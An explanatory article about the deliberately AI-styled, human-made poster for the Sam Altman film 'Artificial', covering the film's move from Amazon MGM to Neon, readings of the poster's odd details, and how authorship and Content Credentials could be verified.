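# The Poster for the Sam Altman Film "Artificial" and Its Imitation AI Errors

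## What is "Artificial", and what happened when its poster came out?

*Artificial* is a comic drama about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Luca Guadagnino directed it, Andrew Garfield plays Altman, and the American distributor Neon plans to open it in cinemas on Christmas Day 2026. On 19 November 2026 Neon released a poster made by a human illustrator, Mike Thompson, with the design studio Gravillis. They gave it deliberate errors so that it would look like an AI-generated image nobody had checked. Garfield stands in a wood with one hand reaching towards the viewer, while behind him an aeroplane flies upside down and the Golden Gate Bridge has sunk into the water.

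Some of the press coverage is confusing because of the phrase "AI errors". An image generator is an AI system that produces pictures, usually from a written description. An AI error is ordinarily a visible fault typical of such pictures, such as a malformed hand or a building that could not stand up. The oddities in the poster are imitation AI errors, which a person put there to look like an image generator's mistakes. Anyone who read only the title of IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial' Unveils Bizarre New Poster With Hidden AI Errors* (2026) would think Neon had used an image generator and missed the faults. The line directly under the title refers to "deliberate AI-style mistakes", and the article then explains that human artists made the poster.

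The word "slop", a dismissive term for low-quality, mass-produced AI material, also recurs in the coverage. *El cartel de la película sobre OpenAi parece slop*, from the Spanish marketing news site Reason Why, says that the poster looks like slop but that humans created it.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without warning. The only reason it gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and it gave no details. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then the chief scientist, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as its chairman, and he resigned within hours.

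More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had offered Altman a job. Sutskever also signed the letter, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the affair. By the night of 21 November, the company had agreed to take Altman back under a mostly new board.

The film industry noticed the episode fairly quickly. *Amazon's MGM is reportedly making a film about Sam Altman* (Morris, 2025) reported in June 2025 that a film about it was in the works, with Guadagnino likely to direct and Garfield the leading contender to play Altman. Nobody had signed a deal yet.

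### Plot and cast

Simon Rich, a former writer for *Saturday Night Live* and the creator of the television comedy *Miracle Workers*, wrote the script. Guadagnino is best known for *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, and had just worked with Garfield on *After the Hunt*. Neon (2026) gave the fullest official account of the production when it announced that it had bought the film. Yura Borisov plays Sutskever, Monica Barbaro plays Murati, and Mark Rylance plays Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who taught Sutskever. Ike Barinholtz plays Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI. Cooper Hoffman plays Brockman, according to the listing for *Artificial* from Burgkino, a Vienna cinema. Neon also names Jason Schwartzman, Zosia Mamet, Chris O'Dowd, Cooper Koch and Billie Lourd, without giving their roles. Guadagnino shot the film in San Francisco and Italy, and the musician Damon Albarn wrote the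 score and some original songs.

The story of *Artificial* seems to start well before the five days, although several outlets describe it as a film about them (e.g. Young, 2026, *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI Movie Artificial Gets First Teaser Trailer*). According to Monica Castillo in The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn't pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI's origins*, it begins with Sutskever feeling undervalued at Google, where he works under Hinton, who wants powerful systems shown to be safe before anyone builds them. Altman and a sceptical Musk recruit Sutskever to a new company with high ethical ambitions. Altman then pushes the company to grow at the expense of those ambitions, until Sutskever has to choose between standing up to his loudest supporter and letting this continue.

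On this account, Sutskever is the emotional centre of the film, and Altman wins him over and then alarms him. Castillo describes Rich's Sutskever as so earnest that he cannot lie, even when the company's future depends on it, in contrast to Altman, whose job is to persuade people. Castillo also mentions a close-up of Garfield's hand as Altman embraces Sutskever and welcomes him into the group. The poster also shows an outstretched hand, as if offering the viewer a similar welcome.

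### How the film passed from Amazon to Neon

Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film arm, originally had the film. In February 2026, Amazon signed a partnership with OpenAI, reportedly worth $50 billion, that included expanding OpenAI's use of Amazon's cloud computing service. In June, Amazon MGM took *Artificial* off its release slate. *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon's Decision* (Welch, 2026) describes heavy criticism of the move, online and within the industry, because it came so soon after the partnership.

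Coverage disagrees on how soon Amazon dropped the film after its OpenAI deal. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* says it happened "just days after" the deal, which appears to be a slip. Welch dates the deal to February and the drop to June. Guthrie County's *Amazon Drops OpenAI Film 'Artificial' After Partnering With AI Company* (2026), a copy of a news report on an Iowa county's website, dated 19 June, also puts four months between them. The difference matters a little because a gap of days would make the deal look like the trigger, while four months leaves time for other things to have happened.

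Amazon's explanation was that "Artificial will be better served if it were released by a different studio", but it did not say why. There are roughly three other explanations, all based on inference or unattributed reports.

The most common explanation is that Amazon did not want to release a hostile film about the head of a company it had just gone into business with. The dates fit, but no document or named witness has connected the two decisions. Altman has denied any involvement. *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation* (Stern, 2026) quotes at length from an interview with *Vanity Fair* in which he was asked whether he or anyone acting for him had spoken to Amazon about the film. He answered, "I did not, and I don't know of anyone else who did," and added that he never discussed it with Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. If true, this rules out a request from Altman,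 but the explanation could still be correct, because Amazon's executives would hardly have needed to be told that the film was awkward for them.

Young gives a different reported reason, that the film turned out darker than Amazon had expected. The timing offers some circumstantial support, since the film was reportedly almost complete and already in test screenings when Amazon let it go, which is about when a studio learns how a film has turned out. But a darker film about Altman would also have been more embarrassing for a partner of OpenAI, so the two explanations may well be the same.

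The third explanation is that the film was not good enough, or not saleable enough. The A.V. Club, writing about the teaser, mentions insiders who said the film had underwhelmed possible buyers. Other companies did turn it down. The title of a June trade report, *Netflix, A24 and Focus Pass on Guadagnino's 'Artificial,' Mubi Circles*, lists three of them and one distributor that was still interested. Amazon's contract with OpenAI cannot directly explain those three refusals, so they give this explanation some support. But the companies may have had their own reasons to be nervous of a film that portrays living and very rich people in this way.

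On the Italian television programme *Otto e Mezzo*, the host, Lilli Gruber, asked Guadagnino why people saw the film as dangerous. He replied that he could not say much while the situation was still going on, according to *Luca Guadagnino Discusses AI After Amazon Drops 'Artificial'*.

On 30 June 2026 Neon announced that it had bought the worldwide rights from Amazon MGM, but did not disclose the price. Neon, which has released two Best Picture winners, *Parasite* and *Anora*, immediately said it would enter *Artificial* in that year's Oscar race. The film already had some publicity because Amazon MGM, a much larger company, had just dropped it, and the public was arguing about why.

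### How the trailers portray Altman

Neon released a short teaser on 8 September. In it, Altman drives up to an isolated compound in a very expensive car and walks through icy blue corridors lined with automatic weapons. An offscreen voice says hopefully that the company has built a machine to solve the world's problems. In reply, Garfield's Altman talks about Pandora's box and promises that "Countries will fall" and industries will collapse. The A.V. Club compared the portrayal to a Bond villain.

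That comparison was also the basis of an early complaint. Albergotti (2026), in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, a column for the news site Semafor, objected that turning a great start-up story into a Bond film without James Bond makes it less interesting than what really happened. Albergotti noted that on the day the teaser came out, OpenAI became the first AI company to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. To Albergotti this was typical of a company that keeps reaching impressive milestones while fighting off terrible publicity, and a portrait that showed only the menace would leave out the milestones.

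The criticism seems fair to the teaser, but it was premature as a criticism of the film, and the later evidence is mixed. In a review of the film, Castillo calls Garfield's Altman a manipulative Bond villain, so the teaser did not misrepresent the character. But Castillo also describes a film that puts human drama well ahead of technology and centres on a shy researcher with a bad conscience.

The full trailer followed on 18 November, the day before the poster, and starts more gently. In The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield makes Sam Altman almost charming in full Artificial trailer*, Drew Gillis found Garfield's grin and easy manner nearly winning at first. Then the nonchalance about the technology turns into what Gillis calls a frightening breach of public trust, and a bunker appears.

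Strange (2026), in *Sam Altman Can't Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for 'Artificial'*, took a harsher view of the same footage. Strange sees the trailer as being about Altman's loose relationship with the truth and his disregard for safety. In one scene Altman protests that he is not a scientist, which Strange reads as an attack on the idea that the public face of a technology company must also be its inventor. In another, his staff beg him to take AI safety more seriously while he plays Candy Crush on his phone. Strange also asks whether Guadagnino and Rich got the details right or whether Amazon was right to walk away.

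The emphasis on lying is based on real events, since the board's stated reason for dismissing Altman was a lack of candour. The phone game and the armed bunker, however, are shorthand for a character and aren't evidence about Altman himself.

### Altman's answer and the first reviews

Altman had seen a trailer, though apparently not the film, when he spoke to *Vanity Fair*. He said that Garfield "did walk like me" and that the film might be good, but he did not expect it to be otherwise accurate. The only specific detail he corrected was the bunker, saying "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall." He did admit to a "survivalist mindset" and to owning a ranch that can run off the grid, so the scene exaggerates something real. These were his own remarks, not a statement from OpenAI.

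In the same interview, Altman said he went out for coffee one morning during the shoot and found cameras in his street, along with Garfield, who was dressed like him and carrying the same kind of backpack. He said they waved to each other and that it felt like a glitch in a simulation. Garfield flatly denies the story in *'I Wasn't There'* (Italiano, 2026). Altman may have waved at a stand-in, but that is a guess.

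Critics first saw the film on Monday 5 October, at its world premiere at the New York Film Festival. Dellinger (2026), in *The Reviews Are In*, reported that by the next afternoon the review-counting site Rotten Tomatoes had it at 92%, with 11 of 12 reviews favourable. This is a small sample, and festival audiences are often generous. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, quotes his reply to a friend the morning after the premiere: "Brilliant. And scary." Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, expected most people to compare it with *The Social Network*, David Fincher's film about the founding of Facebook, in which Garfield also appeared, but thought *The Wolf of Wall Street* was closer. Fincher had made Mark Zuckerberg recognisably human, whereas the Altman of *Artificial* reminded Ryan of Scorsese's partying fraudster, with the future of humanity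 in his hands instead of a brokerage. The headline of ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) was cooler, saying that the film "doesn't make" a bigger splash, a pun on the title of Guadagnino's earlier film *A Bigger Splash*.

The good reviews are some evidence against the story that Amazon and the other buyers had seen a weak film. They do not disprove it, because a distributor, unlike a critic, has to guess what a film will earn.

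### The order of events

By mid-November, when Neon released the poster, the film had a public reputation as an unflattering comedy about a man who could not be trusted, made by people whom a large technology company had dropped.

- **18 November 2026.** The full trailer appears.
- **19 November.** Neon releases the poster. Viewers start to find odd details in it and to trade theories about them, and some compare it to an I Spy puzzle, the children's game of spotting hidden objects in a crowded picture.
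- **20 November.** IBTimes UK reports both the guessing game and the fact that human artists made the picture. Anyone following the story in the press had to wait about a day for the answer.
- **21 November.** Fear (2026), in *This human-made AI poster proves we've officially gone full circle*, covers it for the design site Creative Bloq. The phrase "human-made AI poster" makes sense only if "AI" describes the look of the thing.
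- **23 November.** Reason Why publishes its account, with a making-of video from Neon that shows the work in progress. Neon had therefore released the video by this date, within four days of the poster. On the same day the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, a Cologne newspaper, runs an article by Christian Bos. Bos, in *Kinoplakat für „Artificial“*, calls the poster a hand-painted work that feigns an AI look.
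- **25 December.** *Artificial* is due to open in selected American cinemas.
- **8 January 2027.** The wide American release follows, according to Strange. The A.V. Club's piece on the full trailer gives 10 January, but that is a Sunday, and American films normally open on a Friday, which the 8th is. Reason Why also gives 8 January. It does not name a country, but it writes for readers in Spain, so this is presumably the Spanish opening as well.

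## What is wrong in the picture, and what did viewers think it meant?

The poster shows Andrew Garfield, as Altman, on a hillside path among trees, reaching one hand out towards the viewer. Behind him are mountains, San Francisco Bay, the Golden Gate Bridge and the city. The Italian online newspaper Il Post, in *La locandina di “Artificial” di Guadagnino si è fatta notare* (2026), says the picture looks normal until one examines it, and Reason Why had the same impression. But Padilla (2026), in *Genios*, an article for the Mexican site Sopitas, thought it looked fake at first glance.

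Accounts of Garfield's pose differ a little. IBTimes UK describes him as standing, Il Post as walking along the path, and the picture caption in Fear's article as "heading into the woods". Il Post also mentions the lettering on his backpack, which would be hard to see if he were squarely facing the viewer. He is probably walking away and turning back with his hand out, as if to bring somebody along the path, which leads to a hole in the ground.

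### The odd details

Padilla gives the fullest inventory, with four enlarged details from the picture. Il Post adds some oddities in the figure of Garfield himself. With the shorter lists in Reason Why and IBTimes UK, they come to this:

- The tree next to Garfield has a face in it, with a very long nose. Il Post describes it as a stylised face in the grain of the wood.
- Some of the tree's branches are snakes.
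- In the sky, close to the snakes, an aeroplane is flying upside down.
- Lower down, the Golden Gate Bridge is in the water. IBTimes UK calls it partially submerged and says it appears to sink, while Padilla has the sea covering it.
- Near the bridge, a road runs up against a green hill.
- Garfield's path leads to a black hole under a tree, like an animal's burrow.
- Garfield's features are too heavily drawn, and his eyes have a strange glow.
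- The lettering on his backpack looks like a logo that somebody made in a few seconds with AI.

The accounts of the road are the hardest to reconcile. IBTimes UK describes a road leading towards a hillside. Padilla says that a tunnel with a green hill blocks the way for cars. Reason Why mentions no road, but lists a bridge that leads nowhere, separately from the sunken Golden Gate. All three most likely mean a roadway that ends at a slope where there should be a way through. The real highway north from the Golden Gate Bridge soon enters a tunnel through the Marin hills, so an artist would only have to block the tunnel to get this effect. But Reason Why may be describing a second bridge that the others left out.

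Only the tree face, the aeroplane and the sunken bridge appear in all four accounts. Il Post leaves out the snakes, the road and the burrow, and Padilla leaves out the glowing eyes and the backpack. Some of the items may not be imitation AI errors, because people who know that a picture contains deliberate errors start to see other oddities in it as deliberate too. Heavily drawn features, for example, are common in painted film posters, so Il Post may be counting Thompson's ordinary style as a mistake.

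### The guessing game

According to IBTimes UK, fans who noticed the details began an online guessing game about them, and some compared the picture to an I Spy puzzle. Unlike an I Spy book, the poster has no list of objects to find, so viewers could not tell whether they had found everything or whether a particular oddity was just clumsy drawing.

Fear compared searching the poster for errors to an "Easter egg hunt" and "a game of spot the slop". An Easter egg is a joke or reference that filmmakers hide for fans to find. Spotting slop is usually less friendly, because people search a suspicious picture for an extra finger or garbled sign so they can accuse someone of using an image generator. Viewers could search the poster in the same way, but they had nobody to accuse.

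Reason Why noticed a tiny line of type running vertically at the bottom right of the poster, stating that humans created the work. A viewer who searched the edges as carefully as the trees could have learned whether AI made the poster without reading any press coverage.

It is hard to know how many people joined in or what most of them concluded. Il Post says only that the poster attracted far more notice than usual. The detailed interpretations come mainly from journalists, above all Padilla, who wrote on 20 November and already knew that an artist had put the errors in on purpose. That knowledge probably shaped the search for meaning, since someone who thinks software botched an aeroplane has no reason to ask what the aeroplane stands for.

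### The face and the snakes

Padilla interprets the face in the tree as Pinocchio, representing the accumulated lies people have told about AI's development and reach. Pinocchio is the wooden puppet in Carlo Collodi's 1883 novel whose nose grows when he lies. The story begins with a talking log, so a tree is a fitting place for him. Il Post mentions the very long nose but doesn't name Pinocchio, whom Italian readers would easily recognize.

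This interpretation has the most support from the film's publicity, because it fits the full trailer's emphasis on lying. Padilla's version is about lies told by the whole industry, but a narrower reading seems better. The lies in the trailer are Altman's own, and the position of the face, right beside Garfield, also suggests one particular liar.

Pinocchio is also an artificial boy who wants to be real. That meaning would suit the title *Artificial* just as well, though it would also suit many other films. In Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), for example, a robot boy hears the story of Pinocchio and sets off to find the Blue Fairy so that she can make him human. The long nose doesn't show which meaning Thompson had in mind, because an artist who wanted only the puppet would still have to draw it to make him recognisable.

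Padilla points out the snakes but does not interpret them. They could well refer to the Garden of Eden, since the picture has a tree with a snake in it and a man holding out his hand. In the Bible, the snake persuades Eve to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. This reading would fit the teaser, in which Altman talks about Pandora's box, another story about something people should have left alone. It would also fit a review in the culture magazine PopMatters, *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times* (Yorke, 2026), which calls Garfield, the film's lead, "diabolical" and finds in the film a rot at the heart of the American dream.

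But Eden is even more of a stock image for AI than Pinocchio is. The robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), for instance, is named Ava, which is close to Eve. A snake can just as easily mean treachery, which in a film about a boardroom coup could refer to Altman or to the directors who dismissed him. With so many possible meanings, at least one was likely to fit the film.

### The bridge, the road and the aeroplane

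Padilla suggests that the flooded bridge might refer to global warming or, more directly, to the amount of water that AI needs. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, often use water for cooling.

The warming explanation depends on whether the sea has risen or the bridge has sunk. Padilla describes the sea as having risen over the bridge, which suggests warming. Il Post and IBTimes UK both describe the bridge as sinking into the water, which would have nothing to do with the climate. Taken literally, the warming explanation would also imply an extreme forecast. The roadway of the real bridge is nearly 70 metres up, and to reach it the sea would have to rise by about as much as it would if all the ice on Earth melted. But a symbol can exaggerate, so this is a weak objection.

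More basically, the water explanation fits poorly with the usual complaint about data centres, which is that they take fresh water from places that are short of it. An artist making that point would more naturally paint an empty reservoir than a bay with too much water.

Neither Pinocchio nor the drowned Golden Gate Bridge has much to do with the film, as far as the publicity shows. Flickering Myth's *Andrew Garfield is OpenAI’s Sam Altman in trailer for Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial* describes a comedy drama about the company's rise and a battle over control. A drowned landmark could illustrate Altman's promise in the teaser, reported by The A.V. Club, that countries will fall, but it would suit almost any other catastrophe as well. Film-makers have been wrecking the bridge since at least 1955, when a giant octopus attacked it in *It Came from Beneath the Sea*, and a tsunami destroyed it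 in *San Andreas* (2015). Spielberg's *A.I.* contains both Pinocchio and a flooded city: melting ice caps have drowned New York, and the robot boy finds his Blue Fairy underwater at Coney Island. This suggests that neither image refers to Altman in particular. The only local element is the choice of bridge, and the simplest explanation is that OpenAI is in San Francisco.

Padilla's only comment on the blocked road is that it could refer to progress. This could mean that AI is a dead end, or that something is holding progress up. Those opinions are nearly opposite, and the film's Hinton and Altman might each hold a different one. Since both could accept Padilla's interpretation, it doesn't explain much about the poster.

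Padilla does not interpret the aeroplane, and the caption beneath the enlargement just calls it senseless, which may well be right. With some effort, one could read it as a machine out of control or a world turned upside down, but flying upside down is also the most noticeable thing that can be wrong with an airliner. If Thompson wanted people to look harder at the rest of the picture, the aeroplane would be a good way to prompt them.

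### The hole under the tree

Padilla thinks the black hole at the end of the path resembles the rabbit hole in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and could be the entrance to a world without apparent rules of logic. This reading also explains the rest of the picture, including the aeroplanes that fly upside down and the branches that are snakes.

It would also explain the outstretched hand, if Garfield is turning back to the viewer as he walks. Altman would then be the rabbit, inviting people to follow him somewhere he has not described. That matches how he recruits Sutskever in the film.

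The rabbit hole is a weaker sign of what this film is about. *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines keep people in a simulated world, used the same passage from Carroll, and its hero has to decide whether to find out how deep the rabbit hole goes. "Going down a rabbit hole" is also an everyday phrase for spending hours on the internet without meaning to.

The dark hole in the ground, at the end of a path that only Altman seems to know, could also be a bunker, a more literal reading that Padilla does not mention. Both trailers include Altman's fortified retreat, and it was prominent enough in the September teaser that Tech Times UK's *Sam Altman's AI Doomsday Fears Come to Life in 'Artificial'* (2026) put the bunker in its headline. The flooded bridge would then be the disaster he is going there to avoid. Unlike the Alice reading, this connects two of the details to each other and to something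 distinctive in the publicity. However, Padilla compares the hole to a burrow, and nothing in the description resembles a door or anything else man-made. The bunker reading is a guess, no better confirmed than Padilla's.

### "The wanderer above the sea of slop"

Bos's article in the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* has the headline "Der Wanderer über dem Slop-Meer" ("The wanderer above the sea of slop"). This is a pun that replaces *Nebel* (fog) with *Slop* in the title of Caspar David Friedrich's painting *Der Wanderer über dem Nebelmeer* (*Wanderer above the Sea of Fog*, about 1818), which many Germans would recognise at once. Another version of the headline calls the poster a stroke of genius.

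In Friedrich's painting, a man in a dark green coat stands on a rock with a walking stick, his back to the viewer. Fog fills the valleys below him, with crags and a few trees sticking up out of it and mountains in the distance. The poster also shows a lone man on high ground in front of a wide, hilly landscape, but the land is partly covered by water instead of fog. Both pictures are upright, which is unusual for a landscape but normal for a film poster.

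Friedrich's wanderer looks at the view with his face hidden, so the viewer tends to look past him and share it. Garfield instead looks at the viewer and ignores the view, even though a famous bridge is going under behind him. The painting leaves most of its landscape to the imagination, while the poster shows everything clearly, and much of it is wrong.

The poster resembles Friedrich's painting in one more way, whether or not anyone intended it. Friedrich never saw the scene he painted. He put it together in the studio from sketches made at different places in the sandstone mountains south-east of Dresden. He produced a convincing landscape that does not exist, which is roughly what people now expect from an image generator. But Friedrich's rocks look plausible, and a visitor would need to know the region well to notice that the scene is invented.

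The pun is an apt interpretation because it gives the figure of Altman a meaning that the separate details do not. Friedrich's wanderer comes upon the fog by chance, whereas Altman, who runs a company that sells image generators, would be standing above a sea he had helped to fill. That meaning is more specific to OpenAI than the flooded bridge or the rabbit hole. But the pun comes from a headline, which is no evidence that Thompson was thinking of Friedrich. The painting is so well known that almost any picture of a solitary man and a large view will remind somebody of it.

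### What the makers have confirmed

Neither Thompson nor Neon appears to have explained any individual detail. The closest thing to a statement of intent is a report in Il Post, which does not quote Thompson, that he chose the style to give viewers the slightly disturbing feeling known as the uncanny valley. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori introduced this idea in 1970, proposing that people like robots more as they look more human, until the likeness is almost complete, when liking suddenly turns into unease.

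If that was the aim, a detail only has to make the viewer uneasy and need not stand for anything. This explains the aeroplane, the eyes and the backpack better than the long nose and the snakes, which people associated with lying and temptation long before Thompson painted them. An illustrator who could have chosen any disturbing face for a poster about a man with a reputation for lying is unlikely to have chosen that nose by accident. The picture therefore probably mixes symbols with plain nonsense, and it is difficult to tell from outside which details are which. Neon has little reason to explain them, since people would then have less to argue about.

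Interpretations of the poster as a whole are better supported than interpretations of its parts. Reason Why sees the poster as a declaration of intent that reflects the film's tone and its approach to OpenAI, and also as reassurance that human talent prevailed in making the film. The obvious joke, that the advertisement for a film about an AI company looks as if AI had botched it, is enough to support the point about tone. The joke also adds something missing from the earlier publicity. Lainey Gossip's *luca guadagnino has entered awards chat with teaser for artificial* had described Guadagnino as a director who likes to push buttons and Rich as a writer who finds the sublime in the ridiculous, but found the September teaser closer to conventional prestige drama than to subversion. The poster's inverted airliner above a sinking bridge fits that description of Rich much better than the teaser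 did.

Padilla concludes more broadly that a human can imitate an AI's errors and give them meaning, and that an AI could never have such an intention. Thompson certainly imitated the errors, and presumably meant something by at least a few of them. The poster gives less support to the claim about AI. Somebody could have asked an image generator for a drowned bridge and a long-nosed face in a tree. The intention would then have been that person's, and Padilla could have found the same references to lies and rising seas in the result.

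## Who made the poster, and what shows that it was not AI-generated?

Almost all the evidence that people made the poster comes from Neon, the company that released it. This evidence consists of the credit to Thompson and Gravillis, the tiny printed line and the making-of video. Most film posters come with less evidence than this, and Neon's account is very probably true. But nobody outside the production seems to have checked it, and the news reports mostly repeat it.

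### The illustrator and the studio

Gravillis is a Los Angeles studio that designs film posters and other advertising for entertainment companies. Kenny Gravillis, who founded it with DeAnna Gravillis, came from the record business, where he was the art director for the Roots' album *Things Fall Apart* (1999).

Il Post calls Thompson a human illustrator, and the rest of the coverage adds nothing about his career. A well-known American editorial cartoonist has the same name, but nothing connects the cartoonist with this poster.

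Reports also differ on whether Thompson is part of the design studio Gravillis. Padilla, in *Genios*, describes an unnamed artist who is part of Gravillis. Reason Why lists Thompson and Gravillis as separate parties that worked with Neon. Reason Why's version seems more likely, because design studios often hire freelance illustrators for painted posters.

It is not clear who had the idea. Il Post says Thompson chose the style, while Reason Why treats the poster as clever marketing by Neon. Usually the distributor writes a brief, the studio proposes ideas and directs the artwork, and the illustrator paints it, so the idea could have started with any of the three. Even if Thompson thought of the upside-down aeroplane, somebody at Neon had to approve it.

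### The making-of video

Neon captioned its video "Art Made by Humans". Neither Il Post nor Reason Why describes the stages shown in the video or names the tools used.

Those details matter because some kinds of footage are much better evidence than others. A continuous shot of Thompson's hand making the picture would be fairly strong evidence. A time-lapse of a computer screen would be weaker because it would not show the person working. A few stages fading into one another would show only that somebody had several versions of the picture.

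The reports also don't establish whether Thompson used real paint. Bos calls the poster *handgemalt*, or hand-painted, which could mean physical paint or a stylus on a tablet. Illustrators call both painting, since the hand places each stroke either way. Most commercial illustration is now digital, so this poster probably is too, but that is a guess.

The possible proof depends on whether the poster was painted on board or digitally. An expert can examine a painting on board for pencil lines under the paint, corrections and the thickness of the brushwork. A digital painting has no physical original, so anyone checking it would need the working files.

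### The line at the edge

Reason Why gives the tiny line in Spanish, as "Obra creada por humanos" ("work created by humans"), so the original English is uncertain. It may well match the video's caption, because *obra* is an ordinary Spanish word for a work of art, but "Artwork created by humans" would have the same Spanish translation.

Reason Why describes the line as a twist on the usual warning that an image was made with AI. Such warnings are now common: Instagram puts an "AI info" label on some pictures, and China has required labels on AI-generated material since September 2025. They are meant for people who would otherwise take a picture for human work, but Neon could reasonably expect people to think its poster was AI-generated, because it shows an upside-down aeroplane.

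The credits of the television series *Pluribus* (2025) similarly say that humans made the show, while those of the horror film *Heretic* (2024) say that nobody used generative AI in making it. The *Heretic* wording is stricter because it rules out the use of generative AI. Someone who generated a background with AI and painted a figure over it could call the result "made by humans" without quite lying, so Neon's line is a rather weak statement about AI, even if Neon meant it strictly.

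The line also has no authority beyond Neon's own. Anyone can print the same words on a generated picture.

### How much the credit and the video prove

A name on a picture can be weak evidence of who made it. May (2026) reported in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* that ChatGPT had been signing fake *New Yorker* cartoons with the names of real cartoonists. One shows Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, with Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER", in the bottom right corner. The image generator had presumably learned that such cartoons have a signature there.

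Neon's credit is much better evidence than that kind of signature. Neon publicly named a working illustrator and an established studio, either of which could contradict a false credit. Thompson would also risk his living by going along with one, since he depends on clients believing that he can paint. Neon did have a motive to exaggerate, because the joke fails if an image generator made the poster. But it could easily afford a real illustration, so it had little to gain from a lie that several people would have to keep up.

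The video is weaker evidence than one might expect. In 2024 Lvmin Zhang and colleagues released Paints-Undo, a program that takes a finished picture and generates steps by which someone might have drawn it, from rough sketch to final colour. The output looks much like the time-lapse recordings that digital artists post of their work. Video generators can also produce footage of a hand holding a brush.

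An older method needs no fake footage. An artist could generate a picture, put it on a second screen and copy it by hand on camera. Every stroke in the video would be real, but the image generator would have produced the design.

The video is therefore convincing mainly because of who published it and who appears in it. The same footage from an anonymous account would prove little, but none of this is a reason to think that Neon faked anything.

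### Whether AI could have supplied references

The credit, the printed line and the video do not rule out the use of AI before the painting began. Illustrators rarely work purely from imagination. A painter of this scene would probably want photographs of Garfield, the bridge and an airliner for reference, and some illustrators now use AI-generated pictures for this.

Thompson had an unusually good reason to use an image generator while working on this poster. Imitating AI errors requires knowing what they look like, and the quickest way to learn is to generate a few dozen images and study them. There is no evidence that Thompson did this. If he did, most people would probably still call the poster human-made, just as a portrait painted from a photograph is still a painting.

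Other uses would be more contentious. He could have asked an image generator for several compositions and redrawn the best one, or painted over a generated landscape. Many illustrators would object to the second, and they would probably disagree among themselves about the first. "Made by humans" does not specify which of these uses Neon would rule out. If Neon said that nobody used an image generator at any stage, that would answer the question, at least for people who trust Neon.

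### Working files and dated drafts

The next evidence to request for a digital painting is the layered working file. Painting programs let an artist keep the sky, the tree and the figure on separate layers, whereas an image generator normally produces one flat picture. A real working file also tends to contain an early sketch at the bottom, abandoned attempts that the artist has hidden, and parts of the landscape that the figure now covers.

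Layered image files have become easier to fake. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Layered, released in December 2025, splits a flat picture into separate layers and fills in what lay behind each object. A forger could start from its output but would still have to add the untidiness of a real working file.

Dated drafts are probably better evidence. Thompson, Gravillis and Neon must have exchanged sketches, comments and corrections over weeks or months. A long correspondence that is stored on several companies' mail servers and refers to unused sketches is much harder to forge than the date of a file on one's own computer. The messages would probably also show who thought of the errors and whether anyone shared AI-generated pictures as examples.

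Anyone who registers a work with the US Copyright Office must disclose AI-generated material if it is more than trivial. Knowingly making a false statement about this is an offence, though the maximum fine is only $2,500. Registering the poster without such a disclosure would put on record a formal statement that the registrant could be fined for knowingly falsifying, but it would not prove that a human made the poster.

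Proof also helps only if somebody is willing to look at it. In late 2022 a moderator of Reddit's main art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran over a painting that looked AI-generated. Moran offered to show the working files, but the moderator replied that it did not matter whether Moran had painted it, because the design looked so much like AI. Thompson was in a much better position, since he had a distributor to explain that the poster resembled AI work on purpose.

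### How Content Credentials work

A Content Credential is a signed record of a file's history, usually stored in the file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and several other organisations founded in 2021. OpenAI later joined its steering committee, and began attaching these records to its generated images in 2024. An image from ChatGPT may therefore have a better record of its origin than one painted by a person.

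Suppose that Thompson painted the poster in a program that supports the standard, with the feature switched on. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The program notes what happens to the file, for example that somebody created it, painted on it, imported a photograph or used a built-in AI tool. The standard calls these notes assertions. They can also include the type of source, with different codes for a camera image, a digital picture made by a person and the output of a trained AI model.
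2. When Thompson exports the picture, the program calculates a hash of the image data. This is a short string of characters that comes out completely different if anyone changes even a single pixel.
3. The program ties the hash and the assertions together in a claim, and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate identifies the holder of the key, which is normally the company behind the program.
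4. A viewer's software calculates the hash again, checks the signature and compares the certificate with a list of trusted issuers. If somebody has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.
5. If Gravillis then opens the file in another supporting program to add the title, that program keeps Thompson's record as an "ingredient" and signs a new record that refers to it. Each later version can therefore lead back to the earlier ones.

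The signature protects the record from tampering but doesn't make it complete, because the program logs only what happens inside it, and often only in summary. If Thompson copied a generated picture from a second screen, the log would show only that someone painted. If he imported a generated picture that had no record of its own, the log would show the import but not where the picture came from.

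The certificate also identifies the software, not the artist. To bind his name to the file, Thompson would need to add a separate signed statement of identity, which a companion standard supports.

Signing systems can also fail, even when the cryptography works as designed. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

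### What happens when the record disappears

The most common problem is that pictures lose their Content Credentials when people share them. Social networks usually shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, and often discard the extra data in the file, including any credential. A screenshot also loses this data, because it creates a new file.

If a platform removes a picture's record, viewers can't distinguish the picture from one that never had a record. The check would visibly fail if the platform changed the pixels but left the old record in place, because the hash would no longer match.

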